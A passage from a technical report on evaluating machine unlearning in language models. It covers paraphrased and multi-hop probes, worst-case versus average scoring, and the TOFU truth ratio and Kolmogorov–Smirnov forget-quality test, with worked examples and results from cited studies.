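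| Model | ROUGE-L, original wording | ROUGE-L, reworded | Probability of the answer, original wording | Probability of the answer, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 39.6 | 35.8 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 73.2 | 46.0 | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 71.0 | 47.3 | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| PERMU | 34.9 | 29.6 | 39.0 | 31.6 |

Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO assign the answer a far higher probability than the reference model does, in either wording, so both have under-forgotten. But rewording lowered every score in the table, so the results don't show that paraphrases bring out facts that the original questions missed. They don't show the reverse either, because the comparison lacks the original model's scores on the reworded questions. In the SAUL experiment, which used a smaller model, rewording alone cut the original model's ROUGE score on the same share of TOFU from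 0.83 to 0.45. Rewording alone may also explain much of the drop for gradient ascent and NPO.

### Averaging the answers or taking the worst case

With several wordings of each question, the tester has to turn several answers into one verdict. Let *I*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers wording *j* of question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with *N* questions and *k* wordings of each. The average score is

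average = (1/*Nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *I*ᵢⱼ.

Worst-case scoring counts a fact as forgotten only if none of its wordings brings it out:

worst case = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *I*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose a forget set has ten facts, each with 15 wordings. One model correctly answers all 15 wordings of a single fact and fails on every other fact. Another correctly answers one or two wordings of every fact, for a total of 15 correct answers. Both models average 10%, but the worst-case score is 10% for the first and 100% for the second.

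The average score across paraphrases estimates how often a user who asks in an ordinary way will get the answer, which may be enough for a company that wants to limit how often its chatbot repeats something. A person who has asked for an address to be erased cares whether anyone can get it, so the worst case is more relevant. Singh and colleagues use worst-case scoring on the forget set for this reason. They use the average on the retain set, since a model that usually remembers a permitted fact is still useful.

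### How much did the verdict change?

Singh and colleagues tested these rules on a dataset they call LPF (Less Prominent Facts), which Peleg and colleagues call LKF in their work on SUITE. It has 100 forget questions about five historical events, including the Salem trials and the Challenger disaster, whose answers are short names, dates and places. Three small language models each wrote five paraphrases of every question. The researchers gave the tested model each paraphrase twice, once alone and once after three retain-set questions with their answers, which encourage the model to answer rather than refuse. They counted a fact as forgotten only if Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that none of the 30 prompts had produced the correct answer.

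For the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this raised forget-set accuracy by 31 percentage points over asking each question once, to 76%. For models that had briefly unlearned the facts in their original wording, it raised accuracy by up to 43 points, with the largest rise for RMU. Most of the original model's gain came from the paraphrases, since its accuracy reached 71% without the added examples. Adding fill-in-the-blank questions and questions with the start of the answer as a hint raised the worst-case score by one point for NPO and did not raise it for any other model.

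They ran the same comparison on RWKU, with Phi-3 Mini unlearning ten famous people at once and nine paraphrases of each question. These are the percentages of questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | Asked once | Any paraphrase | Any paraphrase, with or without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 40.5 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
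| NPO | 24.4 | 42.0 | 50.4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 11.5 | 22.1 |

Part of each rise is unrelated to unlearning, because the original model's score rises too. Dividing each score by the original model's score in the same column roughly corrects for this. By that measure, the model unlearned with NPO kept 40% of the facts when the tester asked once, 57% with paraphrases and 64% with both kinds of prompt. The model unlearned with gradient difference kept 0%, 16% and 28%, respectively.

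The last two columns also show that a worst-case score can combine facts that come out both with and without the examples and facts that come out only one way. For NPO, the paraphrases brought out 42.0% of the facts without the examples and 49.6% with them, but only 50.4% together. About 41% therefore came out both ways, which is good evidence that the model still holds those facts. For gradient difference, the figures were 11.5% and 12.4%, and 22.1% together, so only 1.8% came out both ways, compared with the 1.4% expected if the two sets were independent. The model may hold weak traces of many facts that surface unpredictably, or some of its answers may have been lucky guesses about famous people over 18 attempts. Putting the same prompts to a model that never learned about those people would help distinguish these explanations, if such a model existed.

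Combining many answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, independently each time, 30 prompts will make 26% of fully forgotten facts look remembered. This doesn't seem to have happened on LPF, where JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, scored 0%. But JensUn's fixed reply is "No idea", which a judge can hardly mistake for a name or a date, so this result tests the judge less than fluent wrong answers would. Six people reviewed 360 of the judge's verdicts, and all six agreed with one another on 96.7% of them. Replacing the judge with a newer Gemini model moved the scores by at most one point.

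### Fifteen chances to get it right

If each wording brings out a fact with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *k* wordings does so with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of a right answer per wording | 1 wording | 5 wordings | 9 wordings | 15 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 37% | 54% |
| 10% (knows the decade, guesses the year) | 10% | 41% | 61% | 79% |
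| 25% (guesses among four options) | 25% | 76% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% (guesses yes or no) | 50% | 97% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A fact with a 5% chance of surfacing in any one wording would therefore have a 54% chance of surfacing in at least one of 15, and so would count as remembered more often than not. In practice the chance is lower, because wordings that mean the same thing tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance would stay at 5%.

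The LPF results show how strong this correlation can be. The original model answered about 45% of the questions when each was asked once. If its answers to different wordings had been independent, 15 wordings would have drawn out practically every fact, but they drew out 71%. The model recalled some facts easily and others not at all, presumably because it had never learned those.

Guessing is a more serious problem. A model that knows nothing and guesses afresh each time has a 99% chance of getting a four-option question right at least once in 15 attempts. If it always picks the same option, the chance is 25%. A tester usually doesn't know which of these is closer to how the model guesses, so a worst-case score on multiple-choice questions is very weak evidence of what the model knows. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Singh and colleagues point out that TOFU has many, such as whether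 Takashi Nakamura has received international recognition for his works, and they wrote LPF partly to avoid them.

Worst-case scoring therefore suits open questions with answers that are hard to guess. Some open questions can still have few likely answers. If there are only 12 plausible birth cities, as in Kaleem's experiment, 15 independent random guesses will include the right one 73% of the time.

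For guessable questions, the tester can instead require a minimum number of right answers. A model that guesses at random each time among four options gets nine or more of 15 right only 0.4% of the time. The cutoff works only if the tester also reshuffles the options, since a model that always picks the same letter could otherwise be right all 15 times. The cutoff will miss facts that the model recalls only occasionally, which worst-case scoring is good at finding.

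The formula also shows why a score of zero can mislead. If 18% of all possible wordings would bring out a fact, 15 wordings chosen independently will all miss it about 5% of the time. Paraphrases from a few small models given the same instructions are less varied than independent wordings, so they can all miss the fact more often. Adding wordings can raise the worst-case score but never lower it, so a result from nine paraphrases isn't comparable with one from 15.

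More paraphrases can't settle whether a fact is gone or suppressed, though, as a further experiment by Singh and colleagues shows. They retrained unlearned models on 200 general-knowledge questions that had nothing to do with LPF:

| Method | Worst-case score after unlearning | After unrelated retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% |

The retraining didn't teach the LPF facts, so the model unlearned with gradient difference must have retained many of them, although 30 prompts per fact had brought out almost none. Gradient difference ranked ahead of RMU by worst-case score before retraining but behind it afterwards. JensUn's score stayed low after this retraining, but rose to 23% when the researchers retrained the same model on LPF's retain set instead. With twice as many unlearning steps, the score after that second kind of retraining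 was only 3%.

### Changing more than the wording

Some tests go beyond paraphrase. UGBench illustrates four kinds of change with the question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" and the answer "Prince William".

| Change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | Which person is Prince Charles's son? | Fact and answer |
| Subject replaced | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | Fact and answer, if the model knows the full name |
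| Reversed | Who is the father of Prince William? | Fact, but not the answer |
| One-step | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? | Neither, though the fact is needed to reach the answer |

Only the first two are paraphrases in the sense used here. A model that has unlearned nothing can still fail the reversed question, because models often learn a fact in one direction only. The one-step question also requires knowing William's birthday, so a model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know that date. The example is also flawed because Charles has two sons, so a model that correctly answers "Prince Harry" would be marked wrong for not matching the reference answer.

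Wang and colleagues built the last three kinds of question from ZsRE, a dataset from research on editing facts in models. Most methods did badly on one-step questions and on questions that used another name for the subject, where scores stayed very high. The best results on replaced subjects came from a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and instead uses the prompt to instruct the model to answer as if it had never known about the subject. The model presumably recognises the person under either name and follows the instruction. This suppresses the fact without removing it, so a good result on reworded questions doesn't prove removal.

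Two years before SAUL, Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, had already put TOFU's facts into multiple-choice questions and four other formats:

- Cloze tests leave out a name or other detail near the end of a passage, and the model fills it in.
- Analogies show the link between, say, a retained author's name and birthplace, then give a forgotten author's name and ask for the matching detail.
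- Odd-one-out questions mix one item from the forget set with items from the retain set, or the other way round, and ask which doesn't belong.
- Comprehension questions supply the facts in the prompt, so the model only has to read them.

The last two formats don't test directly for a stored fact. In the odd-one-out format, a model that has unlearned the forget set should do better than before, because only some of the names are still familiar to it. In the comprehension format, unlearning should make no difference. If the model can't repeat an answer given in the prompt, the training has damaged its ability to read or taught it to avoid that answer.

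Joshi and colleagues applied gradient ascent and two related methods to Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. On ordinary questions, the unlearned models scored far below the models that had learned the facts, which suggested that unlearning had worked. On cloze tests the gap was smaller, and the unlearned models scored well above models that had never seen TOFU. Comprehension also got worse after unlearning, even for retain-set facts. No format was consistently the most revealing. For some facts a model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer in another format, and for others it nearly answered the ordinary question but failed in other formats.

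Raw scores in different formats aren't comparable, because each has its own scoring rule and difficulty. Cloze scores were so low that the researchers multiplied them by ten to make them visible on a chart. A fairer comparison places each score between the two models that bracket it:

share kept = (unlearned − never taught) / (taught − never taught).

Suppose a never-taught model scores 0.36 on ordinary questions, a taught model 0.98 and the unlearned model 0.50. The unlearned model has kept 0.14/0.62, or 23%, of the gain from teaching. If their cloze scores are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.06, the share kept is 67%, even though 0.06 is a low score.

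Rewording can matter for multiple-choice questions as well. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) examined only the prompts and answers of unlearned models, and found that simply rephrasing WMDP questions could raise accuracy sharply. This might be because the unlearning methods had taught the models to react to particular technical terms, as RMU seems to have done with the word "Challenger" in SUITE. But a change in accuracy is informative only when averaged over many questions, because any single right answer could be a guess.

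### Facts taught in only one wording

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that unlearning worked better on facts that models had learned from several paraphrased descriptions. This may be because varied wording leads a model to store a fact in a form that doesn't depend on any one sentence, so training against one wording affects the others too.

The SAUL results fit this explanation. In TOFU, the model is trained on each fact through a single question and answer, and rewording the questions cut the original model's score on retain-set facts from 90.0% to 56.8%. For facts about the real world, which appeared many times in its original training data, the score fell by less than one point. The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the gap.

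Using varied wordings during unlearning seems to matter less. When Singh and colleagues kept the amount of training about the same, ten passes over the questions with five paraphrases of each caused about as much forgetting as 60 passes over the original wording alone. With paraphrases, the worst-case score was lower for RMU (12% instead of 19%) but slightly higher for NPO (6% instead of 3%).

A benchmark that teaches each fact in one wording may therefore make unlearning look harder than it would be for facts learned from varied text. Yet Borisiuk and colleagues found that popular facts, which models have presumably read in many wordings, were harder to remove than rare ones. Popular facts also appear far more often, and this repetition may make them harder to remove by more than the varied wording makes them easier. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to teach some facts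 many times in one wording and others equally often in varied wordings.

Test builders who invent their facts can avoid much of this trouble by teaching the model each fact in several wordings and reserving other wordings for the test. They should also apply the known-fact filter to each test wording, not just to each fact.

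## How does the truth ratio compare a paraphrased answer with false ones?

Testers can also reword the answer instead of the question. For each TOFU question, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the true answer and five false answers in the same form. They then measured how probable a model finds each one. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in:

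| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Original, used to teach the fact | Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction. |
| Paraphrase | Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction. |
| One of the false answers | Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance. |

The truth ratio is the average probability of the false answers divided by the probability of the paraphrase, with each probability adjusted for length:

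*R* = [(1/*n*) Σᵢ *P*(*f*ᵢ|*q*)^(1/|*f*ᵢ|)] / *P*(*t*|*q*)^(1/|*t*|).

Here *q* is the question, *t* the paraphrased true answer, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ the false answers, and |*t*| the number of tokens in *t*. Suppose the five false answers have adjusted probabilities of 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, which average 0.10, and the paraphrase has 0.40. The truth ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. Despite its name, the ratio is low when the paraphrased true answer has a higher adjusted probability than the average false answer.

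As before, adjusting for length keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. The ratio uses a paraphrase of the correct answer because the model was trained on the original wording, which may have made it far more probable than other ways of stating the same fact. The model wasn't trained on the false answers, so comparing them with the original would partly measure how well the model memorized that wording.

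The length adjustment also makes the ratio less sensitive to whether the model knows the fact when answers are long. Suppose two ten-token answers differ only in the last token, where the model finds the true word 100 times as probable as the false one. The ratio is 0.01^(1/10), or 0.63, which looks like a mild preference. With three-token answers, the same knowledge would give 0.22. TOFU's answers tend to be long because GPT-4 was instructed to make them detailed and self-contained. A tester can therefore conclude little from a ratio of 0.63 on one question without knowing what other models score on it.

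### What a ratio of 1 can mean

The ratio depends only on how the true and false answers compare, and not on how probable any of them is. These invented models show what follows:

| Model | False answers, average | True answer | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Refuses to answer but still favours the truth | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Has no preference for the truth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
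| Has broken down and finds every sensible answer improbable | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Avoids the truth | 0.10 | 0.025 | 4 |

This is an advantage with the model that refuses, because its ratio is the same as before unlearning even though its written answers reveal nothing. It is a drawback with the model that has broken down, because the ratio doesn't distinguish it from a model that has only stopped preferring the true answer.

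Maini and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Some of the models they unlearned with gradient ascent scored close to a reference model on the forget set, and they warn that models producing gibberish can do so. They therefore read the result alongside model utility, which combines scores on the retain set, real authors and world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers (probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio on each of the three sets), so one very low number pulls the whole score down.

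### Forget quality and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

A model that never learned the facts won't have a ratio of exactly 1 on every question. If romance is a more common genre than historical fiction, such a model may well assign a higher probability to the false answer about Montenegro than to the true one. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model's ratios across the whole forget set with the reference model's, and call the result forget quality.

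For each model, the tester works out *F*(*x*), the share of forget-set questions with a ratio of at most *x*. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.6, compared with 50% of the reference model's, the gap at 0.6 is 0.20. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap at any value of *x*:

*D* = maxₓ |*F*_U(*x*) − *F*_R(*x*)|,

where U is the unlearned model and R the reference model. The test converts *D* into a p-value, and this p-value is the forget quality. When both models answer the same *N* questions, the approximation that Maini and colleagues give rearranges to

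*p* ≈ 2 exp(−*N* *D*²).

The p-value is the chance of getting a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios were drawn at random from the same distribution. A low value is evidence that the distributions differ. A high value means only that the test didn't detect a difference, perhaps because there were too few questions. A p-value therefore can't measure confidence that the distributions are the same, although Maini and colleagues describe forget quality that way.

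The number of questions matters a great deal:

| Forget set | Forget quality if the gap is 0.20 | Gap at which forget quality falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 authors, 40 questions | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 authors, 200 questions | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 20 authors, 400 questions | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A gap that passes easily on the smallest forget set fails badly on the largest. In their own checks, Maini and colleagues compared reference models with a Llama-2-7B model that had been trained on all 200 authors and had not undergone unlearning. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹ on 400 questions and 0.0005 on 40. These p-values imply gaps of about 0.33 and 0.45 respectively, so the comparison with the larger gap had by far the higher p-value. Chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer questions, which may explain some of the difference. Forget quality is therefore not comparable between TOFU's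 1%, 5% and 10% versions, and a tester should also report the gap, *D*.

*CLEAR* (2024), a version of the TOFU task with images, also raises doubts about the p-value as a score. It compared the p-value with two standard measures of the distance between distributions, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein, and found that only the p-value was not monotonic.

### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

*DP2Unlearning* (2025) counts a p-value of 0.05 or more as good forgetting. Suppose a model must forget 20 authors and matches the reference model exactly on 19 of them, but remembers everything about the twentieth. Only 20 of the 400 truth ratios differ, so the gap can't exceed 0.05, and the p-value (forget quality) is about 0.7 or higher. The model passes even though one author's erasure request has failed.

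The test also does not account for which question each ratio belongs to. If the unlearned model had the same 400 ratios as the reference model but on different questions, the gap would be zero. Comparing the two models question by question, or author by author, would reveal the mismatch.

To support a claim that two models match, the tester needs a test designed for that purpose, such as two one-sided tests. The tester chooses a margin in advance and claims a match only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction, so a small sample makes the claim harder to establish. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) applied this procedure to image classifiers with a margin of five percentage points, and found no earlier use of it for such claims in unlearning research. To use it on TOFU, someone would first have to decide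 how large a gap between truth ratios is harmless.

A low p-value can also be misleading. Maini and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B that had never seen any TOFU author with the reference models on the forget set. The p-value was 0.17 with 40 questions, 0.03 with 200 and 0.003 with 400. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the model fails the test on the two larger sets, which cover 10 and 20 authors, even though it never learned about any of them. The reference models had learned about the other invented authors, so they had presumably picked up the style of the answers and the sort of details these authors have. Maini and colleagues conclude from these results that the test can't distinguish the two kinds of model, but only the result for the smallest forget set supports that.

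They also predicted that a model with random parameters would pass on the forget set, because it should assign true and false answers about equally low probabilities. It failed, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ on 400 questions, as low as for the model that had learned every fact. A random model probably has a ratio near 1 on almost every question, whereas a reference model's ratios are spread out. Low forget quality can therefore mean either that a model has retained the facts or that it has broken down completely. Plotting the two distributions would show which way the ratios have moved.

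More sensitive tests make false alarms more likely. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) applied a different two-sample test to models that had all been trained from scratch without the forget set, so each was a valid outcome of unlearning by retraining. The test still detected differences between them, because some had been trained with a different batch size or half as many steps. The paper concludes that such a test, though statistically correct, isn't practical for checking whether a model holds information about particular examples, and proposes a three-sample test instead.

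Truth ratios may be less sensitive to such details. When Maini and colleagues compared reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of TOFU, the p-values on shared forget-set questions were between 0.77 and 0.99. But these comparisons used at most 200 questions, and the models were trained in much the same way.

### Without a reference model

Measuring forget quality requires a reference model trained without the forget set. Testers can train one for TOFU, but rarely for facts learned in a model's original training. Miao and colleagues point out that even where retraining is possible, a developer who had the retrained model could use it instead of unlearning anything.

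DCUE is a proposed substitute test for facts taught by fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini first picks out the core words of each true answer, such as "Historical Fiction", and the tester records the probability of only those words, which avoids the dilution described above. The tester does this for the unlearned model and for the open-source model from which it was fine-tuned. The open-source model was not trained on the forget set, but it was not trained on the retain set either. To estimate the effect of the missing retain-set training, the tester compares the two models on a separate set of questions that neither was trained on, and corrects the forget-set comparison accordingly. The last step is again a Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison.

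DCUE doesn't help with facts that the open-source model already knew. For those, a tester can still calculate truth ratios before and after unlearning, but has no target for them. The ratio for a model that never knew the fact depends on how plausible the false answers are, so 1 isn't a safe target. If the false answers are as easy to rule out as Accra is for Benedetto Varchi's birthplace, such a model will probably have a ratio well below 1. Comparing the ratio with a reference model's ratio on the same false answers would account for this.

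### What the model would say

The truth ratio covers only the paraphrase and the five false answers, and the model might never write any of them. The ratio can therefore improve even if the model still gives the answer it was trained on. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make LLaMA3.1-8B unlearn 1% of TOFU. Forget quality, reported as a base-10 logarithm where 0 is best, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But when asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the authors it was meant to forget, the model repeated word for word the training answer that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

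When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, forget quality dropped to −31.05. Comparing 40 ratios with 40 others can't give less than about −22.7, so they may have counted the data differently. Even so, the recited answers are clear evidence that the model had retained them. Using a paraphrase prevents a memorised sentence from inflating the result, but the metric can then miss a model that has kept the sentence, whereas ROUGE would detect it.

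The same experiments weaken the argument that model utility can be used to detect broken models. One method, inverted hinge loss, came close to the best possible forget quality on the 10% forget set and kept good model utility. But when Cho and colleagues asked the resulting model what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did for a living, it wrote "the the the the". Model utility contains no forget-set questions, so it can't detect a model that breaks down only on those questions.

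Three reference models that never learned the answer, trained with different random seeds, assigned probabilities of roughly 0.15 to 0.4 to the statement that the father was a respected dermatologist in Taipei. After NPO, the probability of that answer was about 10⁻¹³. Cho and colleagues' alternative metric, FADE, measures such differences by drawing 100 answers to each question from each model and comparing the probabilities that both models give them. None of the five methods they tested brought a model as close to a reference model as reference models were to one another, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved it further away. FADE requires a reference model, and it gives a worse score for any difference from that model, including a polite refusal that a developer might prefer to a wrong guess.

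### One name for several numbers

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), three of whom co-wrote TOFU, changed the truth ratio in *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework for unlearning tests. They define it as *t*/(*t* + *f*), where *t* is the probability of the paraphrased answer and *f* is that of a false answer. The ratio runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model favours the truth more. They also tested models on paraphrased questions, because TOFU's tests reuse the questions from training.

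They describe TOFU's version as the smaller of *R* and 1/*R*, which measures how evenly the model treats true and false answers. *GROM* (2026) gives the same formula for the forget set, and for the sets that measure model utility it gives 1 − *R*, with negative values set to zero. The different formulas turn the same probabilities into very different scores:

| Model | *R* | Smaller of *R* and 1/*R* | 1 − *R*, at least 0 | OpenUnlearning |
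|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Has no preference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Avoids the truth | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

Taking the smaller of *R* and 1/*R* gives the same score to a model that knows the fact and one that avoids it. This makes some sense for privacy, since either pattern can reveal that the model once learned the fact, but the score cannot be used to tell the two patterns apart.

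Papers also disagree about whether a higher or lower truth ratio on the forget set is better, and either can be right, depending on the formula for the ratio. *Confess What You Know* (2026) treats a higher ratio as better on every set, including the forget set, while *OFMU* (2025) treats a lower ratio on the forget set as more successful forgetting.

Papers also differ in how they average the false answers' probabilities in the numerator. TOFU uses the arithmetic mean, while *GUARD* (2025) and *Replay What Matters* (2026) use the geometric mean. If one false answer has a probability of 0.46 and the other four have 0.01 each, the arithmetic mean is 0.10 and the geometric mean is about 0.02. If the true answer has a probability of 0.10, the truth ratio is 1 with the arithmetic mean and about 0.2 with the geometric mean. A method that replaces each fact with one particular falsehood could therefore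 look successful or unsuccessful depending on which mean the tester used.

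## What do multi-hop questions measure, and why are they often still answered?

The probes described so far each test one fact. A multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts, so it tests whether unlearning a fact also affects the questions that depend on it. For example, to answer "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", a model has to know that Elon Musk runs Tesla and that he was born in Pretoria, though the question mentions neither Musk nor Pretoria.

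Choi and colleagues, whose Tesla example appeared in the first section, define a chain of *n* facts as

*C* = ⟨(*s*₁, *r*₁, *o*₁), …, (*s*ₙ, *r*ₙ, *o*ₙ)⟩, with *o*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ₊₁.

Each triple of subject, relation and object is a link, and the object of one link is the subject of the next. The links here are (Tesla, chief executive officer, Elon Musk) and (Elon Musk, place of birth, Pretoria). Musk is the bridge entity, the unnamed person or thing that connects two links.

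The significance of the answer "Pretoria" depends on which fact the model was supposed to forget. If the forget set contains Musk's birthplace, the model has revealed that fact directly. If the forget set contains the fact that Musk runs Tesla, that fact is only an intermediate step, so "Pretoria" is indirect evidence that the model still connects Tesla with Musk. The model may have reached the answer by another route.

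Benchmarks use both types. The instructions for writing questions in *GONE* (2026) require the answer to be exactly the object of the target fact, and SUITE's indirect questions also ask for the forgotten detail. UGBench's question about the birthday of Prince Charles's son uses the forgotten fact as a step. With questions of this second type, it isn't obvious that the model ought to fail. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a debate over how many hops unlearning should reach, and over whether some multi-hop knowledge should go at all. (Whether a forgotten fact can be deduced from facts the model kept is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

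### Removing one link

Choi and colleagues believe theirs was the first study of how unlearning affects chains. They adapted a dataset for knowledge editing, which replaces facts instead of removing them. Zhong, Wu and colleagues, who developed the dataset, point out in *MQuAKE* that changing one fact should change others. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister.

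To convert the dataset, Choi and colleagues discarded the edits and divided the original facts into a forget set and a retain set. Any fact that appeared in more than two chains went into the retain set's training data. Any chain with at least one forget-set fact counted as a forget-set chain. The full forget set has 1,046 facts and 1,036 chains. The chains average 2.3 links, and most contain one forgotten fact. The main experiment used 523 forgotten facts.

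The researchers unlearned only the single facts and then asked about both the facts and the chains. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set:

| Questions | Probing accuracy before | Probing accuracy after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts | 99.2 | 66.8 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| Chains with a forgotten fact | 98.1 | 90.0 | 29.2 | 29.1 |
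| Retained facts | 98.9 | 94.4 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
| Chains of retained facts | 98.3 | 95.4 | 28.0 | 34.5 |

Measured by probing accuracy, the model missed 33.2% of the forgotten facts but only 10.0% of the chains that contained one. If the forgotten facts are about equally represented in the chains, then in at least 23% of the chains the model got the final answer right even though it missed the forgotten fact when asked directly.

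But the ROUGE-L scores for the same chains were low even before unlearning. Probing accuracy is precision at 1, so a question scores 1 if the correct object is the model's top prediction and 0 otherwise. Choi and colleagues don't say which alternatives the correct object has to beat. The alternatives can hardly include everything the model might write, because a model whose top prediction was right 98% of the time would also write the right answer far more often than a ROUGE-L of 29.2 suggests.

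The scores of collapsed models also suggest that probing accuracy is based on choosing from a short list of answers. Without training on the retain set, every unlearning method made Llama collapse. Its ROUGE-L fell to 1 or below, but its probing accuracy was still between 10% and 33%. Probing accuracy is therefore probably similar to a multiple-choice score, and shows that a model can recognise the answer at the end of a chain more often than it can produce it.

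Comparing the forget set with the retain set changes how large the gap between facts and chains looks. The retain-set rows show what the same training did to facts and chains the model was allowed to keep, so they indicate roughly where the forget-set scores would have ended up without forgetting. By probing accuracy, the forgotten facts ended 29% below that level and their chains 5% below it. By ROUGE-L, the facts ended 29% below and the chains 18% below, because the score hardly moved on forget-set chains but rose by 6.5 points on retain-set chains. Chains were less affected than single facts on both measures, but the gap is much smaller when the model has to write the answer. This comparison assumes that the extra training would have helped both sets equally.

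The results for Phi-3.5-Mini show why the retain-set chains are needed. After the same treatment, its probing accuracy on chains with a forgotten fact rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. Removing a link should not improve the model's knowledge of the chain. Accuracy on the retain-set chains rose too, from 81.5% to 90.2%, perhaps because the retain training included the most common links.

Larger forget sets reduced accuracy on the affected chains through general damage to the model rather than more thorough forgetting, as Choi and colleagues also suspect. When they raised the share of facts to forget from 1% to 10%, Llama's probing accuracy on these chains after NPO dropped from 92.3% to 79.6%, but its accuracy on retain-set chains also dropped, from 96.7% to 84.1%. The affected chains lost 5.1 points more than the retain-set chains with 1% of the facts, 5.2 more with 5% and 4.3 more with 10%.

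A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly while getting an intermediate step wrong. One question in the study asks for the continent of the country of origin of "the Castres Olympique sport's team". The original model replied that the United Kingdom is in Europe, which was marked correct although the expected country was France. (The question is badly worded, and the model may have taken it to mean rugby, which does come from England.) After gradient ascent with retain training, the model named France and then Europe, so the unlearned model gave better evidence of knowing the team's country than the original had. Questions about continents also have so few possible answers that a model can often be right without knowing the country.

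Choi and colleagues propose a remedy called MUNCH, which handles the links separately:

1. GPT-4o splits the question into single-fact questions, such as "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" and "What is the birthplace of that person?"
2. The original model answers each one.
3. The unlearned model computes how improbable it finds each of those answers.
4. If any answer is too improbable, the system replies with something like "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the last answer.

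When MUNCH was added to the Llama model unlearned with NPO, probing accuracy fell from 90.0% to 7.4% on the affected chains and from 95.4% to 86.2% on retain-set chains. MUNCH also stores a list of the forgotten facts and skips the probability check when a question closely matches one, so the unlearned model's uncertainty doesn't explain the whole drop. As the researchers acknowledge, MUNCH doesn't remove any knowledge. It also depends on keeping the original model. A filter in front of the model can therefore produce a low score on chains, as it can on direct questions.

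### Building chains from what the model knows

MQuAKE's chains come from Wikidata, so they may include facts that a particular model never learned. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the test from the original model's own answers. The developer supplies only a name, such as Stephen King.

A program first asks the original model about King from several angles, including related people, lesser-known facts and controversies. A language model then converts the replies into triples such as (Stephen King, wrote, The Shining). The program repeats this for the people and things that turn up in the triples, and so builds a graph of connected facts. To stop the graph from growing out of control, it explores fewer new items at each step:

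*b*ᵢ = *b*₀ · αⁱ,

where *b*₀ is the number of items found directly from the target and α, the decay factor, is below 1. With α = 0.8, an average graph for a person in RWKU had 57.6 items after one step, 103.7 after two and 140.5 after three. Building a graph took between 228 and 1,942 calls to a model, but testers can reuse it for every unlearning method they apply to that model.

The program also merges aliases by asking the model whether, say, "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King" are the same. The original model judges which facts are relevant to the target and should disappear with it. Finally, the program follows paths through the graph to write questions:

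- One link: Who wrote *The Shining*?
- Two links: Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?
- Three links: Who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?

The first two ask for King himself, and the third uses him as a bridge to his wife, Tabitha. Other three-link questions in the study end with King. The framework therefore includes both types of multi-hop question but doesn't score them separately.

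Shah and colleagues tested 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 sampled questions of each length. The table includes two methods not yet described in this report. ULD trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its predictions from the main model's. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set, measures how its parameters change, and subtracts that change from the original parameters. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column covers facts close to the target that the model should have kept.

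| Method | One link | Two links | Three links | Neighbouring facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 | 98.9 |
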